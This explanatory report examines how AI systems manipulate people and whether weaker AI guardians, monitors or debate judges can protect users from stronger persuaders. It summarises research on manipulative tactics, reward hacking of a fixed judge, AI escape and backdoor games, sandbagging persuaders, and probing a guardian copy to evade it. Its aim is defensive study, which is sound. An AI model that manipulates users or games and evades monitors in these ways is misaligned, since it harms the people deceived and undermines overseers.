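*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. By this standard a nutrition label is fine, but a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, even if the benefit justifies it. The health warning is acceptable because its purpose is obvious. The investment list is manipulative if the firm chose the years to mislead, because Ruth can't see the years it left out. The verdict on the flattery depends on whether she recognises it as a sales technique.

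The main objection is that guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, yet most people would call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that the manipulator in such cases has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats secrecy as a good but fallible indicator of manipulation. The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks manipulation doesn't require secrecy, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what is going on. If manipulation had to be secret, a guardian could end it by exposing it, but the "Sponsored" labels described earlier exposed a motive and barely changed what people chose.

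A third account, which the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on less important things. Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless suspicion, is a standard example. The health warning is acceptable as long as it is meant to cause a level of fear that fits Ruth's risk. The flattery is manipulative if the chatbot is trying to give her an inflated opinion of her taste, and the list is manipulative if the firm wants her to believe that the fund usually wins.

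Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires the belief or emotion to be faulty, or only the manipulator to think it is. The account also doesn't easily cover nagging and emotional blackmail, which work by pressure and don't require trickery. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, although this leaves open what the two have in common.

### When the sender is an AI

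All of these accounts were easier to apply when the manipulator was human, because they often refer to intentions, and researchers disagree about whether language models have any. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, propose four features to look for instead:

- **Incentive:** influencing people earns the system a better score in training. A system that recommends videos, for example, may score better if it makes its users' tastes more predictable.
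- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how to reach an objective. Researchers could test this by changing the situation and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person would have been better off without the influence.

Incentives, intent and harm each cause problems in a definition of manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it, and it could manipulate someone by chance without an incentive. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition that leaves it out would count a single accident during training as manipulation. To measure harm, researchers have to estimate how a person would have changed anyway and then decide which changes are bad. That decision is political when the changes concern someone's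 views.

Three of these features concern the system or its effects more than the wording, so two identical messages can deserve different verdicts. A health service's AI might send the photograph because developers trained it to give people an accurate idea of their risk. Another might send it because developers rewarded it for clicks and it learned that fear gets more clicks. The second has a worrying incentive, even if this message helps Ruth. The shop's chatbot probably has an incentive to influence her but may do little harm. The investment list could have all four features.

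A guardian can rarely examine a stranger's AI, so it would need rougher evidence of intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several substitutes, including the designers' intentions, the product's purpose and the foreseeable effects.

### A list of tactics

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) rank six groups of persuasive mechanisms by how likely they are to damage a person's ability to decide. Deception and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting rank highest and personalisation ranks lowest, with human-like behaviour, building rapport, and changing how choices appear in between. The researchers focus on the process of persuasion because its results vary so much. Advice to count calories, for instance, may help one person and harm another who is already underweight.

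The list includes flattery, cherry-picking and fearmongering. Fearmongering means exaggerating or inventing a danger, so an accurate health warning should be acceptable. A filter could recognise the flattery from the text alone, but it would need medical facts to tell a fair warning from fearmongering and the fund's full record to notice the cherry-picking.

This approach is the easiest to automate. Developers can give a language model the definitions or train it on examples that people have labelled. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a safety filter that performed well after training on as few as 80 examples. But their list also includes politeness and shared interests, which Ruth's real friends use as much as Daniel does. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach might cite sound research and shame a client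 about their body in the same conversation.

### What would Ruth think if she knew more?

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) judges a message by its effect on the reader. A message is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs away from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", and manipulative if it does the same to her choices. In these conditions, she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think.

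For beliefs, let *p* be the probability Ruth gives a claim before the message, *r* the probability she gives it afterwards, and *q* the probability she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. The message misleads her if it leaves her further from *q*, that is, if |*r* − *q*| > |*p* − *q*|.

Suppose Ruth thinks the fund has a 40% chance of beating the market next year, but would say 20% after spending a weekend studying its full record. If the list raises her estimate to 60%, her error grows from 20 points to 40. If she puts her risk of serious lung disease at 10% but would say 30% if she knew more, a warning that raises her estimate to 25% helps her, while one that raises it to 70% misleads her, even if every word is true. The flattery is manipulative if it makes her buy a coat when, on informed reflection, she would prefer the choice she would have made without it.

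This test covers misleading truths without anyone having to work out what an AI intends. It also relies on Ruth's own judgement rather than a developer's view of what is good for her. Tarsney wants to rule out an AI that hides evidence of vaccine side effects to keep people believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe.

Manipulation is hard to measure because researchers would have to record what people believe before a message, after it, and again once they have had full information and time to think. Tarsney estimates that testing a single model would take thousands of hours of human work, and developers can easily produce new variants. He suggests running a limited number of these experiments and using the results to train a defensive AI, which would add missing context to what other AI systems write. He would also like AI-generated text to come with the name of the model, the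 instructions it received and its unedited output, though a criminal would not comply.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on behaviour cover simpler, less dangerous deception as well as the strategic kind. Under his definition, an AI deceives strategically only if it believes a claim is false and wants someone to believe it, with "belief" and "desire" meant loosely enough to apply to a thermostat. Tarsney's test would count even an honest mistake as deceptive if it misled Ruth. The difference matters to a guardian mostly after the first warning, because an AI that gave Ruth a wrong figure by mistake may accept a correction, while one that is after her money will try something else.

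Tarsney's test probably suits a guardian best, because it also suggests a remedy, which is to give the user the missing information and more time. The guardian could use the list of tactics as a quick first check and reserve fuller research for high-stakes decisions. The table shows what a filter would need to apply each account.

| Account | What a filter would need to know | Could a guardian find out? |
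|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | How the message affected Ruth's thinking | Only from weak signs, such as an unusually quick reply |
| Hidden influence | What the sender intends and what Ruth has noticed | Partly; it could ask her, but the question might prompt her to say yes |
| Trickery | The relevant facts, which emotions would suit them, and what the sender is trying to achieve | Often the facts, but the rest is a matter of judgement |
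| Four features (Carroll and colleagues) | How developers trained the sender's AI, how it behaves in tests, and how Ruth would have fared without it | Rarely, though it could often find out who profits |
| List of tactics (El-Sayed and colleagues) | The text, labelled examples and any facts left out | Mostly |
| Semi-ideal conditions (Tarsney) | Ruth's views before and after the message, and her likely view with more information and time | Only by prediction |

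### Where EU law draws the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
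4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban is broader than the definition of manipulation as hidden influence in two ways. It does not require a human to intend the manipulation, since an AI may learn manipulative techniques from its training data. It can also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist.

The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower in practice. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it explains the AI system's objectives and how the system works. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI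 Practices* adds that using AI to personalise advertisements is "not inherently manipulative".

Ruth's health warning and coat are almost certainly outside the ban, because neither is likely to do significant harm. The investment list might be covered if it cost people their savings. Daniel's messages probably would be too, since he deceives Ruth into sending a password and she could lose her job as a result. A guardian's threshold for warning someone should be much lower than the law's threshold for a fine, because a mistaken warning does far less harm than a mistaken fine.

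### Do people and models agree?

Two people can apply the same clear definition differently. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, suggest that there may be no clear boundary between rational and manipulative persuasion, and give the selective use of facts as an example. To test whether people apply a definition consistently, researchers can ask several of them to label the same messages and measure how often they agree.

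Simple percentages can mislead here. If almost every message is honest, two people who label everything "honest" without reading it will agree almost every time. Researchers therefore often use kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two people judge the same 100 messages and each labels half of them manipulative. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.40.

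In a pilot for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 chatbot replies, with kappas from .352 to .486, moderate agreement at best. A language model did the same task, and its kappas with the researchers ranged from .010 to .106. If the labels were evenly split, as in the example above, these kappas would mean that the researchers agreed on roughly 68 to 74 of the 100 replies, and the model agreed with them on about 51 to 55.

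The two researchers disagreed despite knowing the tactics well. But they were trying to infer particular tactics and hidden incentives, which is harder than deciding whether a reply is suspicious. The pilot was also small, and a different model or better instructions might have worked better. Smith and colleagues did not pursue the approach, and they consider automatic detection an unsolved problem even for researchers with datasets built for the purpose.

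The detectors described earlier are hard to compare with this one because each study used a different standard. The DISARM pilot used human labels, Poonsiriwong and colleagues used steering attempts they planned, and Shen and colleagues used changes in belief. A filter could match human labels perfectly and still miss the messages that change people's minds.

One advantage of a personal guardian over a general filter is that it needs to match only its user's idea of manipulation. Ruth's guardian could learn hers from messages she labels herself. She should probably label them before she meets someone like Daniel, because by the third week of talking to him she would label all his messages honest.

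### Why most alerts would be wrong

Even a filter with a clear standard and few errors can raise mostly false alarms when the base rate, the share of messages that are manipulative, is low. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is manipulative, and a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 messages, 100 are manipulative and the filter catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts are correct, or about 1 in 12.

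Catching more manipulation would barely help, because even a filter that caught all 100 manipulative messages would be right in only 1 alert in 11. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make nearly half of the alerts right. Current detectors may be far from that rate. The watchdog built by Poonsiriwong and colleagues missed about 10% of manipulative messages and wrongly flagged 22% of the others. If it kept those error rates in everyday use, only about 1 alert in 250 would be right. Its false-alarm rate might be lower outside an experiment full of manipulation, but it would have to fall more than 200-fold to reach 0.1%.

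Evidence from a whole conversation can help if the filter combines it sensibly. Suppose each conversation has 50 messages, and a manipulative one contains 10 manipulative messages. With the same base rate, 5 conversations in 1,000 are manipulative. A filter that warned the user after any single flag would wrongly interrupt about 39% of honest conversations, because it could make a mistake on any of the 50 messages. If it waited for three flags, it would wrongly interrupt only about 1.4%, or 14 of the 995 honest conversations, and still catch nearly all 5 manipulative ones. About 1 alert in 4 would be right, even though the filter is no better at judging a single message.

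This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated, which is too optimistic. A filter that mistakes a friend's teasing for manipulation once will probably make the same mistake again. Waiting for more flags also gives an attacker time, so a guardian should not wait for a third flag when the first message asks for a password.

Checking facts outside the conversation provides more independent evidence. Suppose the guardian looks up the employer that each flagged person claims to have, and finds no trace of it for 60% of the manipulators and 2% of the honest people. These percentages are invented to illustrate how much a second source can add. Of the 5 manipulative conversations, 3 would fail both checks, compared with an average of 0.3 of the 14 honest ones. If the guardian raised an alert only when a conversation failed both checks, more than nine in ten alerts would be right,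 but it would miss the other two manipulators.

The sender's incentives can help by changing the base rate. Manipulation is presumably much more common among strangers who ask for money or a password than among everyone who writes to Ruth. If 1 in 20 messages from such strangers were manipulative, the original filter, with its 90% and 1% rates, would be right in about 5 alerts out of 6. An incentive is not proof of manipulation, since an honest shop also profits when Ruth buys a coat. But the guardian can use incentives to decide which messages to check most closely, and should do so even when the sender is no longer a stranger. By the third week Daniel may look like a trusted friend, but he is still asking for access to a payment system that is worth a great deal to him.

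## Can a weaker guardian protect people from a stronger persuader?

A guardian can probably protect people from a somewhat more capable persuader, because it can notice a dangerous request, check a fact or advise waiting without having to win an argument. In simulations, guardians much weaker than the hostile AI cut its success by more than half, although nobody had told the hostile AIs that a guardian might be there. Protection is far less certain against a persuader that has practised against the guardian or can keep trying for months.

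Guardians will often be weaker than the persuaders they protect against. An attacker can use the best available model on a few valuable targets. A guardian that reads every message has to be cheap to run, and one that works on a phone has to be small. A misaligned AI might also be more capable than any model the public can use. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the persuader and the guardian.

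### What helps the guardian

Recognising a trick can take less ability than inventing one. Many plans for using weak AI models to supervise strong ones rely on a similar assumption, that it is easier to identify or criticise a correct answer than to produce it, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) note in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For example, someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one. Similarly, Daniel needs three weeks of skilful conversation before Ruth is ready to send her password, but her guardian only needs to know that she shouldn't send it to a man she has never met.

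The guardian can also look outside the conversation. However well Daniel writes, his messages can't put his name on a firm's staff list.

The guardian also has no stake in the outcome. Daniel can exploit Ruth's wish to balance her accounts and her wish to keep a friend, but her guardian has no accounts to finish and no friendship with him.

The most useful thing a guardian can do is advise someone not to decide today. It can do this without refuting the persuader, as long as it recognizes that an offer is important, hard to reverse and not yet checked. An honest adviser can usually wait a day. But delay is harmful when a deadline is real, and it does nothing against a persuader that slowly changes someone's opinions, because there is no single decision to postpone. A persuader could also split a large request into steps that each seem too small to delay.

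### What helps the persuader

A more capable persuader can mislead people with true statements by leaving out relevant facts. The guardian needs good knowledge of the subject to detect these omissions, and a stronger model may have more of that knowledge.

A stronger persuader can also build arguments whose flaws take too much work to find. Beth Barnes, who later proposed personal filters, described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose Daniel sends Ruth an investment forecast with 200 assumptions, one of which is badly wrong. If her guardian has time to check only 20 of them at random, it has a one in ten chance of finding the bad one. It could tell her that the forecast is too complicated to check and that she should not invest based on it. That is sound advice, but it would also apply to an honest forecast of the same length.

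Finally, if a company sells the same guardian to millions of people, an attacker can buy a copy and test messages on it until one gets through.

### Wardens of different strengths

Wachowiak and colleagues, who tested a warden on people, also ran thousands of simulated conversations to see how strong a warden has to be. They took a strong, a middle and a weak model from each of seven families, including Claude, Gemini and Llama. The strong model played the adversary, which had a hidden goal, and the weak model played the target, which had to make a decision. Each of the three took a turn as the warden. In the Claude family, for example, Opus 4.6 tried to manipulate Haiku 4.5, while Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or a second Opus 4.6 gave private warnings.

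The 14 scenarios included an impostor seeking classified files and a consultant with a secret financial interest in replacing a team of 15 people with machines. Each conversation lasted eight turns.

| Warden | Adversary's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak, equal to the target | 13.5% |
| Middling | 12.8% |
| Strong, equal to the adversary | 10.8% |

The weak warden provided nearly nine-tenths of the protection that the strong one did. The strong warden was reliably better than the weak one, but the middling warden did not differ reliably from either. The wardens also hindered honest agents, which succeeded 14.8 percentage points less often with a warden present.

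In a second set of simulations, the researchers combined the three most successful adversaries with the three most easily manipulated targets, and tried the weakest warden from each model family. All of these wardens helped, and Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, had the best balance between stopping adversaries and leaving honest agents alone. Instructing the target to be sceptical and to delay a decision if unsure also worked well, though several wardens did better. Part of a weak warden's value may therefore come from making the target more cautious, which takes little intelligence.

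These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen with people. A single model playing the target tended to make the same decision repeatedly, whereas people vary. Averaging over several models brought the results closer to those of the human study, but many differences remained. The simulated targets were generally harder to manipulate than people and much more likely to follow the warden's notes. The warden's effect on them was similar to its effect on people only in the investment scenario. Correct notes will help a model that follows nearly all of them more than they would help Ruth, and mistaken notes will probably do it more harm. The researchers recommend the simulations for comparing wardens, not for estimating how easily people can be manipulated.

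The adversary's success rate varied with the target's assigned personality, from 24.5% to 50% without a warden and from 9.9% to 16% with one.

The adversary was also unprepared for a warden. It had instructions to persuade the other party, sound natural and keep its messages short, but they did not mention a warden. The targets had orders not to reveal the warden's private notes. The adversary might have guessed from a target's replies that someone was advising it, but it had no training in how to respond and could not carry lessons from one conversation to the next. The simulations therefore support the claim that a weak guardian can catch a stronger persuader that isn't trying to avoid it. An adaptive attacker, which changes its behaviour after learning how the defence reacts, is a harder test.

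### When a weak judge hears two strong debaters

Older evidence on the capability gap comes from research on debate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge, human or AI, decides who is right. They hoped the honest side would expose the other's lies. Ruth is in a position similar to the judge's when she hears from both Daniel and her guardian.

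Khan and colleagues gave AI debaters a science-fiction story and a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but a tool showed them which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer from two options. The lone adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

| Judge | No help | Lone adviser | Two opposing debaters |
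|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the AIs more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and using the one that another model found most convincing. AI judges became less accurate when a lone adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters did. Being more persuasive helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

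This is encouraging for guardians, but the two debaters in the main tests were equally skilled. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the honest debater had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. A weaker guardian would presumably make that mistake more often.

The rating system that Khan and colleagues used, called Elo and borrowed from chess, shows what is at stake. Let the *gap* be the number of points by which the dishonest side is the more skilled, and the *advantage* the number of points that the honest side gains from having the truth to defend. Then:

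honest side's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((gap − advantage) ÷ 400))

Suppose arguing for the truth gives a debater a 200-point advantage. The honest side then wins 76% of the time against an equally skilled liar, half the time against a liar who is 200 points better, and only 9% of the time against one who is 600 points better. The 200-point figure is invented, and the real advantage surely varies with the subject. It was probably large in these debates because judges could trust the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, which had no verified quotations, the truth had no reliable advantage on average.

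Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. AI judges again did better with two debaters than with a lone adviser. But when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone. A lone adviser that could choose its own side was just as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right.

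Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge new information. A guardian that tells Ruth something she doesn't know about Daniel is therefore more likely to help than one that only interprets messages she has already read.

### What happens as the gap widens

A judge can also be too weak to benefit from debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the idea that debate is useful only once judges reach a minimum level of ability.

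More recent work supports this idea for AI judges, though not clearly for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Among people who read a debate, the share who chose the correct statement out of two rose from 41% to 58%, which still left 42% wrong. Among people who questioned a single adviser, the share went from 51% to 49%, which could be due to chance, but they became more confident.

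AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

The same small model, Gemma 3 4B, was also among the best weak wardens. The two results are compatible because the tasks were very different. A warden only has to notice pressure or a risky request, and can recommend caution without settling any question of fact. In the debates, the model had to decide which of two scientific claims was true while a far stronger model argued for each. A weak guardian should probably focus on risky requests and signs of pressure, and avoid saying who has the better argument. Otherwise a strong persuader might win over the guardian, and the guardian would then help persuade Ruth.

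Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges that discussed their answers, after giving some judges a false belief and others a true one. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and simulated backgrounds, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A guardian would therefore do better to get a second opinion from a different model than from another copy of itself.

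*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when a critic helps a weak judge. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic, relying on the critic's word instead.

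By analogy, a guardian doesn't have to be more capable than Daniel overall, but it must be better than Ruth at spotting what is wrong, and Ruth must check what it tells her. In the study, one critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. If that holds for people, a guardian can make its best point once and doesn't need to keep arguing with Daniel. Applying these results to people is a reasonable guess at most, because the study tested only five pairings, all with AI judges working on problems with definite answers.

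Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the gap more directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They compared each model's success on each side of each game with its general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

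| Game | What happens | Which side gained more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them | The villagers |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters | The judge; debaters gained almost nothing |
| Backdoor Code | An attacker hides a harmful function in a program and an inspector looks for it | The attacker |
| Wargames | An AI tries to win trust and escape from a fictional company, and a monitor tries to prevent it | The monitor; the escaping AI gained almost nothing |

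In three of the four games, defenders gained more than attackers as models improved. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their harmful functions worked. Working functions written by stronger models were no harder to spot than those written by weaker ones.

But a guardian that gains more from ability is still at a disadvantage if it has much less of it. The researchers calculated the chance that every check would succeed in a chain where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, up to a model 400 points above the first. The chance was 52% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10% in Backdoor Code and 9% in Wargames, and it fell further when the final model was stronger. A company might use such a chain to check that a powerful guardian is loyal, starting with a small trusted model.

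Wargames is the closest of the four to a hostile AI manipulating people, but no people took part. A third model narrated what happened, and in 12% of the games it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, as the person the AI was trying to manipulate. A model that is good at describing an escape in a story may not be good at persuading a real scientist, or the reverse.

### Practising against a fixed defence

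Once a company releases a guardian, attackers can study it, and its behaviour stays much the same until the next update. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show that a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of a judge that never changes. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its answer. The answers improved at first, but later the judge accepted more of them while fewer were correct. This happened sooner when the judge was weaker.

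The researchers then added a critic, a copy of the model being trained, and rewarded it for convincing the judge that answers were wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about 75%, compared with 73% without the critic. An extra round of debate could make up for a weaker judge.

This critic was as strong as the model it criticised and improved along with it. A cheap guardian on a phone would have neither advantage. The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long texts. In early tests without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Similarly, a company that trained a guardian to make users heed its warnings could end up with one that frightens people whether or not they are in danger.

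### Training detectors against persuaders

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, suggested making this kind of practice part of the defence. His proposal, *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?*, drafted in 2022 and published in 2023, has four steps:

1. In a secure environment, developers train a persuader to convince people of statements already known to be true or false. It may manipulate them if that works.
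2. A second AI studies the conversations and describes the tricks in terms that humans can understand and check.
3. Developers train simple detectors to recognise those tricks.
4. The persuader tries again on people who now have a detector's help, and the cycle repeats until it stops finding new tricks.

The developers then release the detectors but never the trained persuader. They repeat the process for each new generation of models, so that the detectors have already seen most of the tricks those models might try. These could be as simple as an appeal to emotion or as subtle as using the word "important" in two slightly different senses.

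Davidson hopes that this contest will settle into an equilibrium that favours the truth. Some ways of arguing, called truth-favouring techniques, work better for true claims than for false ones. A detector that learns to recognise them will tell people that they are a good sign. Persuaders with true claims then have a reason to use them, which gives the detector more examples to learn from. The detector will also warn people about tricks that work equally well for falsehoods, so persuaders will avoid those. A persuader defending a falsehood can then only imitate a truth-favouring technique, and the outcome depends on whether it can do so well enough to fool the detector.

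The argument assumes that the persuader cares only about the current conversation. A persuader that plans ahead might avoid truth-favouring techniques even when it is telling the truth, so that the detector never learns to expect them. A misaligned persuader might also do badly on purpose and save its most effective techniques for later.

A detector could also report probabilities, for instance that deceptive AIs use a certain technique three times as often as honest ones in similar conversations. If 1 in 100 advisers is deceptive, one such sign raises the chance that a particular adviser is deceptive from 1% to only about 3%. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to about 21%, which is enough to justify questioning the adviser but not accusing it.

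Davidson doesn't expect the method to work against superintelligent AI. He suggests that it might let people supervise models trained with perhaps 100 times more computing power than they otherwise could. Some tricks may be impossible for humans to understand, or may work only in a situation that nobody tested. A detector that reads messages one at a time would miss an AI that undermines a group by never saying anything good about it, although researchers could find the pattern by comparing many of its answers. The method needs statements whose truth is known, so it would be hard to use on moral and political questions, where people disagree even about what a good argument is.

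The most serious objection is that the project would create dangerous knowledge. Davidson himself compares it to "gain of function" research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to prepare for it, and he warns that powerful techniques could leak before defences are ready. Fraudsters, advertisers and political campaigns could all use a tested list of ways to manipulate people. Nobody can fix people's weaknesses with an update, as companies do with software. Even without a leak, attackers could buy a guardian and learn manipulation techniques from its explanations.

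One reply is that attackers will probably find the best techniques anyway, so defenders should find them first. This argument is more convincing for tricks that a criminal could discover with an ordinary model than for those that only a very advanced persuader, trained on thousands of volunteers, would find. It would be safer to start with the first kind, which people are also likely to encounter soonest.

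### Why persistence matters

A guardian that usually succeeds can still fail against an attacker that keeps trying. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the guardian would have to limit each attempt's chance of success to about 0.25%. The first three rows of the table apply the formula to the success rates from the warden simulations.

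| Chance per attempt | After 5 attempts | After 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 34.7% (no warden) | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 13.5% (weak warden) | 52% | 94% |
| 10.8% (strong warden) | 44% | 90% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% |

If the attempts were independent, even the strong warden would barely have helped after 20 of them. Repeated attempts on the same person usually aren't independent, because Ruth may grow more suspicious or more tired after each failure. If the 5% means that one person in 20 always falls for a certain trick and the rest never do, repeating it gains the attacker nothing. The formula fits better when a criminal tries 20 different people and needs only one to give in.

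An attacker is more likely to succeed if it can practice privately on its own copy of the guardian. If one draft in ten would get past the guardian, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding such a draft within 44 tries. Ruth and her guardian see only the draft that works. Frequent updates would help, because a message that got past the old version might not get past the new one.

The guardian's best defence against repeated attempts is to make sure an exposed attacker loses contact with Ruth. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 50% chance of exposing the attacker, after which Ruth ends all contact. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's total chance of success is then 5 ÷ (5 + 50), or about 9%. To achieve this, the guardian has to remember earlier attempts and persuade Ruth to block Daniel instead of just turning him down, but it doesn't have to get better at stopping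 a single attempt. The attacker can still come back under another name, and unless the guardian recognises it, it has another 9% chance.

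## What do spam filters, antivirus and phishing warnings show?

Spam filters, antivirus programs and phishing warnings show that an imperfect defence can stop most attacks, even when attackers study it and adapt. But these defences worked partly because attackers sent the same thing to many people, so one victim's report could protect the rest. Attackers also earned so little from each message that blocking most messages could make the attacks unprofitable. A personal AI advisor would benefit much less from these conditions against an AI that writes for one person and can test its messages before sending them.

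### How a spam filter scores a message

The simplest spam filters use hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham found that flagging every email containing the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, but also 1.2% of his legitimate mail. Stricter rules caught more of both. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a better method, a Bayesian filter, which uses a user's own mail to calculate how strongly each word suggests spam.

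The filter starts with two collections of old mail, one of spam and one of honest messages. Graham had about 4,000 of each. For every word, let *s* be the number of times it occurs in the spam divided by the number of spam messages, and *h* the same figure for the honest mail. Then:

spam probability of the word = *s* ÷ (*s* + 2*h*)

Doubling *h* makes the filter less likely to mark honest mail as spam. The filter assigns a spam probability of 0.99 to a word that occurs only in spam, 0.01 to a word that occurs only in honest mail, and 0.4 to a word that is new to the filter.

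When a new message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

spam probability of the message = (*p*₁ × … × *p*₁₅) ÷ [(*p*₁ × … × *p*₁₅) + (1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *p*₁₅)]

In Graham's mail, "promotion" scored 0.99 and "shortest" about 0.05. A message with only those two words would score (0.99 × 0.05) ÷ (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95), or 84%. A real spam message with both words and 13 other telling ones scored 90.3%, just above Graham's 90% threshold for spam. On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages.

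Graham wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail, partly because this makes it harder for spammers to test their messages. He often received legitimate mail about Lisp, a programming language, but never spam that mentioned it, so the word worked almost like a password. A spammer whose message got past one person's filter could not be sure it would get past anyone else's.

Graham also predicted that once filters blocked sales pitches, spam would become a short, friendly note with a link. Daniel's first text to Ruth has neither a pitch nor a link. Since she never marks his messages as spam, a filter like Graham's would count them as legitimate mail and treat the words he uses as evidence that later messages are legitimate too.

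### One report protects many people

A large mail provider can learn from all its users. When some of them report a message, it can look for similar ones and remove them from everyone else's inbox. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model that the company trained on spam, malicious software and phishing (messages that pose as a trusted sender to get a password or make someone open a harmful file). The model blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports each day.

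Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) repeats the figure for phishing and malicious software. Both figures come from Google, which can count a missed attack only if somebody notices it.

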